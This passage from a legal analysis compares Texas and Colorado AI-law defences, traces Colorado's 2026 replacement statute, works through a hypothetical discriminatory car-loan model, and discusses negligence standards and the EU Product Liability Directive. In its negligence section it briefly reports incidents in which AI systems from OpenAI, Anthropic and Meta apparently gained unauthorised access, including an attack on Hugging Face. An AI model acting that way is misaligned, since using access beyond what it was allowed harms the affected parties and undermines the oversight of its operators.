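The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the state's AI Act, would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Its affirmative defence was stricter than the one in Texas.

| | Texas | Colorado's 2024 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the company have discovered the violation? | Yes | Yes |
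| Must it have fixed the violation? | The defence does not mention this | Yes |
| When does it need to follow a framework? | Only if it relies on an internal review | Always |
| Which framework? | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised one | NIST's main framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, another recognised one that is at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general designates |
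| Who has to prove this? | The statute is silent, but a defendant normally has to prove a defence | The company |

Under the first option, a Colorado company had to comply with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so an ISO certificate alone was not enough. The company also bore the burden of proving that it complied with NIST's framework, which would have been difficult because the framework has no fixed requirements. The defence applied only to cases brought by the attorney general, so a company could not use it against a rejected job applicant who sued under an ordinary discrimination law.

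Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked the legislature to reconsider it before its planned start in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), and the start date was later moved to 30 June 2026. Polis set up a working group in October 2025. The legislature adopted the group's March 2026 proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

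By then the AI developer xAI had also challenged the act, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, adds that industry had criticised the act heavily, that a Trump administration executive order challenged state AI laws, and that Colorado's attorney general had confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer.

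Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. It requires companies to tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one about a job, loan or home. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain what part the software played. They can then ask the company to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. The duties start on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

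Colorado's new act has no duty of reasonable care, compulsory risk management or affirmative defence. Legislators probably dropped the defence because they had dropped the duties it was designed for. Whether a company sent a rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days is a simple question of fact, and a good risk management programme would do little to excuse a company that didn't. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) also points out that complying with the act does not protect a company from other laws.

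Colorado has therefore replaced a vague duty and its legal defence with precise duties that address discrimination only indirectly. Rejected borrowers will find it easier to learn that software was involved, but the act no longer requires lenders to look for bias.

### A Texas lender and its NIST records

Suppose a company uses a model to decide on car loans in Texas. The model uses applicants' ZIP codes and approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. A former employee complains to the attorney general that a manager added the ZIP codes to exclude Black customers.

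The result depends partly on what kind of lender it is. Texas treats a federally insured bank as complying with the ban on discrimination if the bank obeys all banking laws. Banks also have their own supervisors. One of them, the federal regulator OCC, has a framework for examiners evaluating banks' use of AI in areas such as credit decisions (OCC, 2026). It covers testing, documentation and internal audit. The lender in this example is not a bank, so it does not have the Texas protection.

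The attorney general cannot prove the case with the impact ratio alone, and so has to show what the manager intended. The lender replies with the records it has kept under the NIST framework.

| Record | What it can help to prove | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement of the model's purpose | The official aim was to predict missed payments | The manager may have had another aim and kept it out of the file |
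| Reasons for using each variable | ZIP codes made the predictions more accurate | A variable can be accurate and still be there for an unlawful reason |
| Results of bias tests | The lender looked for unequal results | They also show that it knew about the gap, and NIST sets no figure by which to call 0.70 acceptable |
| Minutes of internal reviews | When the lender found a problem and what it did | They are no help if the reviewers never found out about the manager's motive |
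| List of the NIST categories applied | Substantial compliance, perhaps | An expert for the state can argue that the lender left out the ones that mattered |

The lender has a strong defence against a lawsuit in the autumn if an internal review uncovered the manager's emails in March and the lender removed the ZIP codes in April. It can show how it discovered the violation and that it substantially complied with a framework. If its engineers found the emails while following up a bias test, it does not need to show that it complied with a framework.

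Now suppose that the March review recorded the ratio of 0.70, accepted it and looked no further. Even if its files are in perfect order, the lender has no defence under the internal review provision, because a low ratio is not a violation in Texas and recording one does not count as discovering a violation. The files can still support an argument that the lender as a company never intended to discriminate. Under US discrimination law, knowing that a policy disadvantages a group is generally different from adopting the policy for that purpose. But the manager's emails would be stronger evidence of intent than a policy document.

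The lender could also use the 60-day period to remove the ZIP codes and change its policies. The chapter does not explain which violations are curable, so it is less clear how the lender could cure the refusals it has already issued. Offering to reconsider those applications would make its position much stronger.

If the lender loses, the size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it treats the model as one uncurable violation, the penalty would be at most $200,000, apart from any daily penalties. If it counts each of 500 rejected applicants separately, the minimum would be $40 million. The ban applies to developing or deploying a system, which favours the lower figure.

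The lender's records might matter more in another state. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations about its AI lending model, including that it failed to test for unequal results. In a case like that, dated bias tests would be direct evidence against the alleged failure to test.

### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

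A court can consider a standard even if no statute mentions it, most often in a negligence claim. The claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. An expert witness may point to a standard to show that the industry knew about a risk and had a practical way to reduce it. The defendant can use the same standard to show that it did what careful companies do.

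*The T.J. Hooper* is the leading American case on the limits of this argument. In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have led them to seek shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court still held the tugs responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is often a good measure of prudence, but that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices. He added that courts must in the end decide what is required.

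If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the July 2026 attack, OpenAI could therefore not win simply by showing that other developers tested their agents the same way. Anthropic and Meta disclosed unauthorised access by their own systems soon afterwards, which might suggest a common practice, but that practice could itself be careless. Similarly, a company's compliance with the NIST framework would be evidence in its favour, but the claimant could still argue that the company had failed to take a cheap and obvious precaution.

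Departing from a voluntary standard is not conclusive evidence of negligence either, since the company may have had a better method. But in many American states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse counts as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. Obeying the statute usually does not prove that the company was careful enough.

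Claimants have also begun to use AI companies' own policies against them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules on how ChatGPT should handle conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and pointed to its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm and require parental consent for users under 18. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack similarly relies on what OpenAI told the public about its controls.

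American courts generally allow a company's internal rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard of care. Otherwise, a company could be liable for missing its own high standards while a competitor with no policy was not. For the Raine family, OpenAI's older rules are useful mainly as evidence that the company knew of the risk and had a feasible way to reduce it. OpenAI's terms of use show what it told users, but not whether its safeguards were adequate for a teenager who ignored those terms.

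### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU makes the consequences of breaking a safety rule more explicit. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several situations.

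One of these concerns mandatory safety requirements. Suppose an insulin pump uses AI to calculate doses and gives a patient far too much insulin. If the patient shows that the pump breached a legal requirement intended to prevent such injuries, the court presumes that the pump was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The court also presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. A company's risk assessments may therefore become evidence for the claimant.

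The presumption does not work in reverse, so manufacturers cannot defeat a claim merely by proving that they followed a standard, although that proof may help them show that they met the legal requirements. They have a defence if complying with the law itself caused the defect, but following a voluntary standard such as EN 18286 would probably not qualify, because they could have chosen another solution.

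A company cannot breach the AI Act's high-risk requirements before their postponed start dates, so until then claimants in these cases will have to rely on other safety laws, such as those on medical devices. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, so it does not help someone who was unfairly refused a loan.

### Do these defences encourage safety or paperwork?

Companies have a reason not to look for faults in their own systems, because what they find may become evidence against them. Some New York employers apparently kept their bias audits private for this reason. A legal defence for companies that discover their own violations makes it less risky to look for them, which is a good argument for offering it.

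Texas and Colorado both required a company to discover the actual violation, which is harder to fake than general compliance. This condition does more than the reference to NIST to stop companies from producing documents instead of safer systems, which is the usual objection to these defences. NIST does not certify compliance with its framework, and a consultant can write policies that no engineer reads. The fabricated records alleged in the Delve case would be an extreme example.

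In Texas the defence probably gives companies little reason to adopt the NIST framework. They can usually avoid a lawsuit by curing the violation within 60 days, and a company that finds a problem through testing has a defence without following the framework. A lender deciding whether to hire a risk management team would also consider that the penalty for a curable violation is at most $12,000. It may still follow the framework to satisfy investors or customers, or to prepare for lawsuits elsewhere.

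Colorado's version offered the public more in return, because a company had to fix the violation as well as find it. The 2024 act would also have required businesses using high-risk AI to report any algorithmic discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. The defence's weakness was that it also required a company to comply with a full risk management framework, whichever of the three options the company chose. Compliance could have been expensive for a small developer and would not have shown that its model was fair.

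Texas could close the main gaps by limiting the defence to companies that discover a violation before the attorney general notifies them, fix it promptly and report it. It could also require specific evidence, such as dated tests of approval rates for each group, instead of referring to a framework. After a complaint, a lender would find it much harder to invent a year of such tests than to write a policy stating a commitment to fairness.
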